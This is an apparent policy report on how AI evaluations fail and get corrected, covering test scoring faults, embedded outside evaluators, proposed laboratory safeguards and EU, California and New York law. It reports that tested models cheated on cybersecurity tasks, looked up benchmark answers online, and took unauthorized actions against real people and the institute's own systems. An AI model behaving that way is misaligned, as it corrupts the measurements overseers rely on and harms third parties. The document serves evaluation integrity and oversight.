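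The July account does not address whether the open connection changed any test scores. A model that looked up a solution online would have gained an undeserved point without harming anyone, and one that spent hours attacking the wrong company might have scored too low. Anthropic uses these evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs, so the misconfiguration could have affected decisions that a search for break-ins does not cover.

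### Cheating and old scores

UK AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, examined undeserved points directly. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside a task's scope or did something the rules forbade. An AI monitor read the full record of each run in the institute's cybersecurity tests and marked attempts to cheat. All five models tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. When the institute asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

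A model's attempt to cheat doesn't distort its score if somebody catches it. UK AISI wrote that its staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had cheated successfully in them. It therefore stands by its past scores. The reliability of this assurance depends on how well the readers detect cheating, which the study can't establish. The institute estimated how much cheating its monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had already found. Those examples excluded any trick that fooled the human readers, so the monitor could miss such a trick too without affecting the estimate.

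The US guidance from NIST in late 2025 uses a broader definition, covering any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule and could not have known better. This makes sense for judging a score, because an accidental shortcut spoils a measurement as much as a deliberate one. The British rates would probably be higher under the American definition.

NIST cites a test by Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, where many of the answers were available, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent. As with SWE-bench Verified, applying the same correction to all other old scores would not make them accurate. A score from a test with open internet access is hard to trust if nobody checked the transcripts. NIST also points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because they put models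 that do the task as intended at a disadvantage.

METR has the same problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. UK AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The result can depend heavily on how METR scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a skilled person eight hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. If METR counted the cheating as success, the model would complete 60 percent and its horizon would be longer than eight hours. If it counted the cheating as failure, the model would complete 40 percent and its horizon would be shorter than eight hours. If it discarded those runs, the model would have solved 40 of 80, and its horizon would be exactly eight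 hours.

None of these rules is obviously right, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. But a trend across several years of models means little unless METR applies one rule to all of them. If it changed the rule, it would have to regrade the older models' runs, which it can do only if it has kept the transcripts.

### An evaluator reports on itself

Soon after the cheating study, UK AISI disclosed a worse problem. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began, and stopped the tests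 within about an hour.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* names both models, gives the number of runs and actions, and describes the institute's own mistakes. The institute had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough." It had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible to the model unless it broke the rules. A model that obeyed the rules in those runs would have scored below its actual ability.

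UK AISI had already seen a milder version of the later incident. In its cheating study, it described a test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve, in which a model used an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The institute said it had since strengthened those systems, but that would not protect strangers on the internet like those affected by the later incident.

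Before publishing, UK AISI notified GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to inform the users the model had contacted. The institute told OpenAI on August 3, six days after discovering the activity. Irregular had warned its customer faster, but the institute gave the public far more information. It also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior and planned an independent review by METR.

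The contrast with Irregular fits the view that organizations disclose flaws when doing so won't do them much harm. UK AISI is publicly funded and has no customers to lose, and by early August two companies had already admitted similar incidents. But money can't be the whole explanation, because a government body also has a reputation to protect, and the report was embarrassing for an institute that advises others on secure testing.

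### The access terms of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic announced the first arrangement on October 15. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information but can't veto its conclusions, which is the central point of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). This is a real change, because METR had reviewed part of the August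 risk report under terms that let Anthropic block publication.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works on Anthropic's premises and computers depends on it operationally, at least in practice. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

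OpenAI's agreements, which it announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Each of the four assessors has an agreed subject, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Team or length | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Six people | Redaction of certain sensitive information, no veto |
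| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Six people, four months | Redaction, and conditions on using staff conversations |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors planned | Not announced | Redaction and possible delay |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks | Redaction, and nothing on internal-only models |
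| OpenAI, Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so.

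Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and has to approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

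The restriction on internal-only models is the hardest to reconcile with public accountability. Transluce will study at least one such model but can't publish any results about it, which effectively gives OpenAI a veto over disclosing them. Companies sometimes use their strongest models internally for months, so the restriction could keep the most important results from the public.

Delaying publication can be legitimate. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. If an assessor finds a way around a safeguard, immediate publication would help attackers. But if the assessor finds that a dangerous-capability test gives wrong scores, attackers usually have less to exploit, and each week of delay adds decisions that rely on those scores.

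### Whether these terms are enough

Supporters of these arrangements can argue that an evaluator doesn't need to publish everything to make flaws difficult to bury. Once six outsiders can read internal documents, a manager has to assume they may find a problem. In the cost model, a higher chance of exposure made concealment less attractive even when the penalties stayed the same. The right to describe redactions also matters, because readers of Apollo's report should at least learn that something has been left out. In Massachusetts, the judge could not ask for the missing breath-test worksheets because he didn't know they were missing.

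METR has already tried a weaker version of this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than trusting each company's account of itself.

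Embedded evaluators can also look at more than a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Critics reply that the company being evaluated still controls too much. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. On this view, the comparison with bank supervisors fails because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced it to invite them, but he says the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about its own pilot, writing that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had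 considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The pilots are also short. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. The six-week pilot at OpenAI has a clear way to escalate disputes but is not continuous. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Even a good report may change nothing. Apollo Research itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may not amount to much if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

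The critics are right that a company can end these arrangements, but doing so publicly would attract attention, which gives an established evaluator some protection. An evaluator might also soften a report to keep its place for the next assessment. Outsiders wouldn't see this, and the right to describe redactions doesn't help if the evaluator never wrote the sentence. For crime laboratories, Koppl proposed assigning work at random and sometimes giving the same evidence to a rival. In these arrangements, by contrast, the companies choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves the individual staff at Transluce.

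The field also relies heavily on METR. By November 2026 it had people inside Anthropic and had agreed to investigate that company's cybersecurity incidents. It was due to assess OpenAI's largest training run, and UK AISI wanted it to review the institute's own incident. METR is a likely choice because it has experience and takes no payment for this work. But if its methods miss a kind of failure, two competing laboratories and a government institute could all receive the same false reassurance.

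## Safeguards for AI laboratories and outside evaluators

OpenAI published the defects in SWE-bench Verified but didn't name any past decisions that had relied on the benchmark's scores, and Anthropic placed its corrected risk rating deep inside a long report. Both companies disclosed these flaws voluntarily, yet people who had relied on the results could easily have missed the disclosures or not known how the flaws affected them. Better procedures would help companies like these, but a company that would rather keep quiet needs checks it can't skip unnoticed. This usually means someone outside the company has to see its records.

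### A register of decisions

A reliance register lists which decisions rest on which version of which evaluation. Without one, the FBI needed years to find the death row cases in its review of 13 examiners, and the Los Angeles laboratory had to search its data for the prosecutions that had used faulty DNA kits.

An AI laboratory would give an evaluation a new version number whenever anyone edited the questions, the scorer or the test environment. Before approving a release or publishing a risk rating, a manager would record the decision, the version, the score, the threshold and any other evidence that pointed the same way. The approval software would block any decision that had not been recorded. Customers and auditors could add their own decisions, so the laboratory would know whom to warn if it found a flaw.

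If each entry in the register takes 15 minutes, recording 40 decisions takes ten hours. The company's lawyers would probably worry more about the register itself, because anyone who sued over a flaw could ask for it. In the cost model, a register makes decisions easier to reopen but flaws more likely to be exposed, so a company inclined to bury flaws would prefer not to keep one. Regulators would therefore have to require it.

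The register is only a proposal for AI evaluations, but companies that sign the EU's code of practice already have to collect some of the same information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code's rules for the most advanced models, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model reaches the market. They must also keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment. They don't have to compile these records until the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the code, asks for them. They also don't have to record which version of a test each decision used, which is the information a look-back review needs most.

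### Transcripts that staff can rescore

Investigators in Colorado could not examine some instrument files because the laboratory had deleted them, while Anthropic was able to search its old transcripts. An AI laboratory should store everything the model received and did in each run, along with the scorer and a copy of the test environment, for as long as any decision in the register relies on the result. Every few months, staff could rescore a random sample of the stored runs with a newer scorer and read some of the transcripts themselves.

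Rescoring can fix a fault in the scorer, but not the ten-minute cutoff in the earlier invented example, because the transcripts don't show what the model would have done with more time. The laboratory also has to keep the old model so that it can run it again with a longer limit.

Storage costs money, and transcripts of weapons tests may contain the answers an attacker wants. That security risk is a good reason to restrict access to the transcripts but a poor reason to delete them, since the company has to protect the model that produced the answers anyway. Anthropic's searches tested this safeguard in practice, and the results were mixed because the first search missed an incident.

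The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires signatories to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they will miss many faults. If a fault spoiled one run in ten, five random transcripts would include a spoiled one only 41 percent of the time. A reviewer would need 29 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a spoiled one, and would still have to notice the problem.

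### Disguised tests with known answers

UK AISI accidentally made a hacking task impossible to solve, and OpenAI found that many coding problems rejected correct answers. A laboratory can look for such faults by planting runs whose correct score it already knows, as Houston does with blood samples. Staff outside the evaluation team would write solutions that the scorer should accept, others that it should reject, and some that cheat. They would mix these with ordinary runs and keep a sealed list of the planted ones, so that they could remove them before anyone calculated a model's score. The list would help prevent a mistake like Houston's accidental upload of made-up DNA profiles.

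If a scorer wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct solutions, planting 20 correct solutions gives a 64 percent chance of revealing the fault, and planting 59 gives a 95 percent chance. This takes more work than keeping the register, because writing a solution to a hard task can take a skilled person hours or days.

Planted runs can also reveal only the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant. UK AISI's check of its cheating monitor has the same weakness. Crime laboratories have tested disguised samples during routine work, but for AI evaluations the method is still mostly a proposal.

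### More than one test behind a release

In the earlier invented case, a company relied on one flawed test and released a model with weaker safeguards than it needed. A company could avoid this by naming two evaluations in advance, with different questions, scorers and test environments, and having an outside evaluator run at least one. It would use ordinary safeguards only if the model stayed below the threshold on both. If the model stayed below the threshold on only one, the company would treat it as dangerous until someone explained the difference.

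The two tests have to be different, as Irregular's three customers learned from their shared environment. Suppose each test misses a dangerous ability 10 percent of the time. If the misses are unrelated, both tests miss it in 1 percent of cases. If a shared environment causes half of each test's misses, both miss it in more than 5 percent.

Adding a second test also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models, and the errors are unrelated, nearly 10 percent of harmless models will fail at least one. A company losing money on a delayed release will want to discard whichever test it dislikes, so it has to set the rule for acting on the results before it sees the scores. The idea is adapted from Koppl's proposal for rival crime laboratories. AI companies already consider several kinds of evidence, but a manager who weighs them case by case can still base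 the decision on one reassuring score.

### When to stop, whom to tell and who decides

People who trust a test tend to explain away signs that it is failing, as O'Meara did with the Massachusetts breath-testing machines and NASA's engineers did with the O-rings. A laboratory can make this harder by writing down in advance which signs require it to suspend a test, such as a scorer that rejects a planted correct solution, a rescoring that changes more than 2 percent of results, or a warning from a supplier. Suspension would stop people from using the test for new decisions but would not automatically withdraw models already on the market.

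False alarms will delay some releases, and a team delayed by several of them will want looser rules. Managers could be allowed to override a trigger, but only in writing, with a reason and an expiry date. The proposal to suspend a doubtful test draws on the ISO standard's rules on faulty laboratory work.

A laboratory also needs a deadline for telling users, because otherwise it can wait until it is sure of everything. The Philadelphia police heard about Anthropic's false tip only after 81 days. Five business days after a trigger is a reasonable limit for a first notice. In that notice, the laboratory would name the version, say whether scores might be too high or too low, and list what is still unknown. Anthropic sent its first notices about the cybersecurity incidents four days after it began searching, so the deadline looks feasible.

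Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and customers who receive too many may stop reading them. But customers can choose to wait for more information only if someone has told them there is a problem. The deadline comes from incident reporting, where signatories of the EU code have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

Someone also needs the authority to declare an evaluation flawed. In Illinois and Colorado, the people with that authority had an interest in finding nothing wrong. An AI laboratory should give it to an executive who has no responsibility for research or products and whom only the board can dismiss. Any employee or outside evaluator could ask that executive for a written decision.

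The EU code has a general version of this rule. A signatory can satisfy part of it by having at least one executive monitor how the company manages risk, provided the executive doesn't also run the business activities that create the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates the arrangement to best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers companies a checklist. The main weakness, which neither the rule nor the checklist removes, is that the executive works for the same company and probably owns shares in it. An outside evaluator with the right to see the executive's decisions would help.

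### Putting old decisions right

The Post Office and the FBI both helped decide how far back to look for the effects of their own flaws. An AI laboratory should instead let some of its customers and an outside evaluator choose the period and the kinds of decisions to review. The laboratory would conduct the review, and the outsiders would check a sample of the cases it called immaterial.

People who don't pay for a review have little reason to keep it small. The laboratory can limit the expense by first rescoring everything cheaply, then rerunning a test only where the answer could change a decision. According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's AI evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators who are short of time and money to start by determining which results are relevant to a decision. Shared control has had one partial test, the FBI's review of hair analysis cases with defense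 groups, which was slow but relatively broad.

A public correction log would help people who never hear from the laboratory directly. Each entry would give the test version, the old and corrected scores, the date staff first suspected the flaw, the date they told users, and the number of decisions that changed. The laboratory would also add a link to the entry in the original system card, where a hospital's auditor would see it.

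An honest company that publishes a log of its errors can look careless beside a rival that publishes nothing. The Netherlands Forensic Institute accepted that risk when it published its error counts, but nobody has measured whether publishing them improved its work. The EU code requires something similar, a changelog in each updated report to the AI Office, though the public may see only a summary.

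### Contracts with outside evaluators

When Irregular learned of the open internet connection in its test environment, it warned OpenAI within two days. A contract could require such warnings by obliging an evaluator to notify every client that has used a faulty environment, without naming the client that found the fault. The notice takes almost no effort to send. In a market with few customers, rivals might guess which company had the problem, but each of them would probably rather know about the fault in its own tests. This requirement is a proposal, though Irregular's warnings show that it is practical.

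Evaluators also need a contractual right to publish corrections. If METR had later found a mistake in its review of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic might have been able to use its veto over publication to block the correction. A better contract would let evaluators correct anything they had published, after giving the company perhaps five days to point out details that would help an attacker. Companies might respond by letting evaluators publish less in the first place, so the right works best alongside a minimum standard for publication.

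In September 2026 more than 100 people signed an open letter proposing standards for outside evaluators of AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them explain publicly where they disagree, which would reduce the field's dependence on METR.

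The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's longer standard, AEF-1, is full of loopholes. He says its check on employment misses people who recently left an AI company, once consulted for one or are waiting for a job offer, and that the forum's rules let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His most difficult objection is that an evaluator who hopes to be given access again next year has a reason to be lenient this year, even if nobody pays for a favorable result.

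Money is the easier part to fix. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the first installment. An evaluator's pay would then not depend on satisfying any one company, but the money would still come from the industry, and the fund is only a proposal. A company could address Bak-Coleman's point about access by promising an evaluator several years of access that the company could end only for a security breach. The drawback is that the company could not end the access early if the evaluator turned out to be incompetent.

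The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment might protect AI companies more than people. The lawyers' report on the Chicago toxicology laboratory similarly protected the university more than it protected people.

### A scoring fault from day 0 to day 90

An invented example shows how these safeguards would work together. An AI laboratory tests models on 200 hacking tasks. To pass a task, a model has to find a password, use it to unlock a second system, and find another password there. An outside evaluator supplies the scorer and updated it five months ago. Since then, the scorer has rejected any correct password with a space after it. Forty decisions rely on this test.

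On day 0, the scorer rejects three of 20 planted correct solutions. This is one of the written triggers, so the approval software blocks new decisions based on the test. On day 1, the executive in charge of evaluations declares a suspected flaw. Engineers find the cause on day 4. On day 5, the executive tells everyone responsible for the 40 decisions, including several customers, that scores may be too low, and the supplier warns its other clients. The first entry appears in the public log on day 7.

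On day 10, a panel of outside evaluators and customers sets the scope of the review. The review covers every result since the update and a sample of older transcripts to check whether the fault started earlier.

Staff then rescore the stored transcripts. If the scorer rejected a correct second password, the task becomes a pass. If it rejected a correct first password, the model never reached the second part, and nobody knows whether it would have passed, so a corrected score is sometimes a range. One model had passed 30 tasks, or 15 percent. Rescoring adds four certain passes and finds 14 tasks that the fault cut short, so the model's score should have been between 17 and 24 percent. The company requires stronger safeguards at 20 percent, and staff can't tell from the transcripts whether the model would have reached that threshold.

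By day 21, staff have sorted the decisions by whether the fault could have changed them:

| What the register and transcripts show | Decisions | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| The score came from the scorer before the update | 9 | Confirms the version |
| The whole range is on the same side of the threshold | 17 | Corrects the score |
| Other evidence had already led to the stricter choice | 8 | Corrects the score |
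| The range crosses the threshold | 6 | Reruns the test |

While a rerun is pending, the laboratory applies the stronger safeguards wherever it controls the model. It finishes all six reruns by day 45, and four of the six decisions stand. The model that had scored 15 percent now scores 22, so the company reverses its decision to release it with ordinary safeguards. A bank that had let a different model work on its network without a person approving each step also reverses its decision after seeing the corrected score.

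The panel spends the next month reading the files on ten of the 34 decisions for which the laboratory did not rerun the test, and it agrees with the laboratory's sorting. On day 90, the laboratory publishes the final log entry. The six reruns cost $120,000, at $20,000 each. Rerunning the test for all 31 decisions made since the update would have cost $620,000.

Without the register, the laboratory would know that the scorer was faulty and which models' scores had changed, but not how many decisions had used those scores, what thresholds applied or that the bank had relied on one of them. Suppose that staff searched their email and found 28 of the 40 decisions. If the other 12 were missing at random, the chance of finding both decisions that needed reversing would be about 48 percent. The staff would have no way to tell that any were missing, so they might report in good faith that the review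 was complete.

Even the register would omit a hospital that read the system card and told nobody. It also would not show whether anyone had misused the model during the months it ran with weak safeguards. To find out, the laboratory would have to search its usage records, and if it had released the weights, those records would not cover copies on other people's computers.

### What the law requires when an evaluation is wrong

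The EU's code contains the clearest duty to correct an evaluation. Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a report arguing that the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that argument, for example developments that suggest the assessment is "materially inaccurate." The company must finish the update within a "reasonable" time and give it to the AI Office within five business days after that. It must publish a summary only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks.

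In the invented example, the company would probably have to report the model that went from 15 to 22 percent. It could argue that the other corrections changed nothing important, and would at first make that judgment itself. The code does not expressly require the company to warn the bank or look for other affected decisions.

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the office requested an evaluation's records,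 they could show whether the company knew of a flaw, as the court-ordered worksheets eventually did in Massachusetts.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new or substantially modified model (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, text effective January 1, 2026). No provision expressly requires the developer to correct an assessment or revise the summary if it later discovers that the assessment was wrong. The law bans misleading statements but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith, so the company in the example could probably defend publishing the 15 percent figure, but probably not repeating it after day 4. It is less clear whether the company could leave the old figure on its website.

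Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger (McGuireWoods, 2025). These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer (Mayer Brown, 2025). Wrong test scores are not among the listed incidents. State officials said that even the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

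New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and amendments the governor signed on March 27, 2026, bring it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A developer that later learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. Developers must also file a statement about their owners, addresses and contacts, and can face a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in it. The act has no such penalty for leaving a wrong evaluation uncorrected. But it lets the state's financial regulator consider additional reporting requirements, so the regulator might be able to add a duty to correct evaluations without a new law.

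| Rule | In force on December 5, 2026 | Duty to correct a wrong evaluation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Yes, though signing the code is voluntary | Yes, if the error undermines the case that risks are acceptable | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Not stated, but a ban on materially false or misleading statements | $1 million per violation |
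| New York, RAISE Act | No, from January 1, 2027 | Not stated, but a similar ban | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A duty to publish also depends on enforcement. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, outsiders had no assessment to check for flaws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents.

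### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders find many flaws that insiders miss or tolerate. Users noticed the difference between Meta's two versions of Llama 4, and an outside biologist pursued problems at the DNA laboratory in Queensland. But a researcher who finds a fault in a company's model may not know whom to tell, and may lose access or be sued for looking.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of conduct for researchers. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. They would also run disclosure programs modeled on bug bounties, in which software firms pay people who report security holes. A shared system would send each report to the other organizations that the flaw might affect.

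The proposal mainly concerns flaws in AI systems, but it would also suit evaluations. A report about a scorer could name the version and include one transcript with the wrong score, so that staff could reproduce the error in minutes. The shared system would do for competing companies what Irregular did informally for its customers. Companies would have to pay people to sort through many weak reports, and some researchers would try to use the legal protection as cover for careless testing. Bug bounties have a long record in software security, but the idea has not been tested for AI evaluations.

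The EU now has official channels too: one for complaints from the public, one for companies that build on other companies' models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers (Gao, 2026, *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" stage*, Yicai). California protects some employees who report dangers or violations and requires an anonymous internal channel, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. But lawmakers removed contractors from those protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Outside evaluators who work as contractors therefore can't count on this law if they reveal a flaw, which is another reason for their contracts to include the right to publish.

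### Confidential reports or publication

Some of the disagreement over disclosure is about who should receive the information. California and New York both favor confidentiality for much of what companies report. In California, summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally go to the Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. The public will get anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Confidentiality can be useful because a company may be franker with an official than with its customers, and because some details of a dangerous-capability test would help people build weapons.

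But a report can't lead a bank to stop relying on a score if the bank never sees the report. Regulators can also depend on publication to learn about problems. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute proposes that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details and the questions themselves. For corrections, this would mean publishing the version, the dates, the size of the error and the kinds of decisions it affected, and giving the transcripts to the regulator. A company could withhold the details of a security hole until it had fixed it, but would still have to warn users at once that a score was unreliable.

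Forensic laboratories in Texas have made hundreds of self-disclosures even though the state's forensic commission meets in public, which suggests that publicity need not stop people from reporting. An AI company might be more reluctant if it lacked the legal protection and the duty to report that those laboratories have.

### Penalties and leniency

Lawmakers have also disagreed about how severely to punish companies. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. New York reduced its limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Companies that count as large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

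Supporters of leniency worry that large fines will discourage companies from reporting problems. The EU code reflects this concern by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But if fines are small for everyone, companies have little reason to report problems early.

A regulator could instead use a written schedule that sets the fine by when the company reports. A company that told users and the regulator within five business days of a trigger would pay no fine, one that reported within 90 days would pay part of the maximum, and one that waited for exposure would pay all of it. By Kaplow and Shavell's rule, with a 30 percent chance of exposure and a $1 million maximum fine, a company that reports itself should be fined at most $300,000. Waiving the fine entirely would therefore save the company only $300,000 on average, less than half the $620,000 it would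 cost to rerun all 31 tests in the invented example. In Europe, a company with $500 million in revenue could face a fine of at least $15 million, so at the same 30 percent chance of exposure, the waiver would be worth $4.5 million or more.

The schedule borrows from economic theory, and nobody has tested it on AI evaluations. A company could try to cheat by not writing down when it first suspected a flaw. Automatic records from planted tests would make that harder, because the software would log the date the scorer failed. Another objection is that leniency rewards a company for reporting a problem it caused, so the discount should apply only to the fine. The company would still have to pay for the reruns and help customers like the bank correct their decisions.
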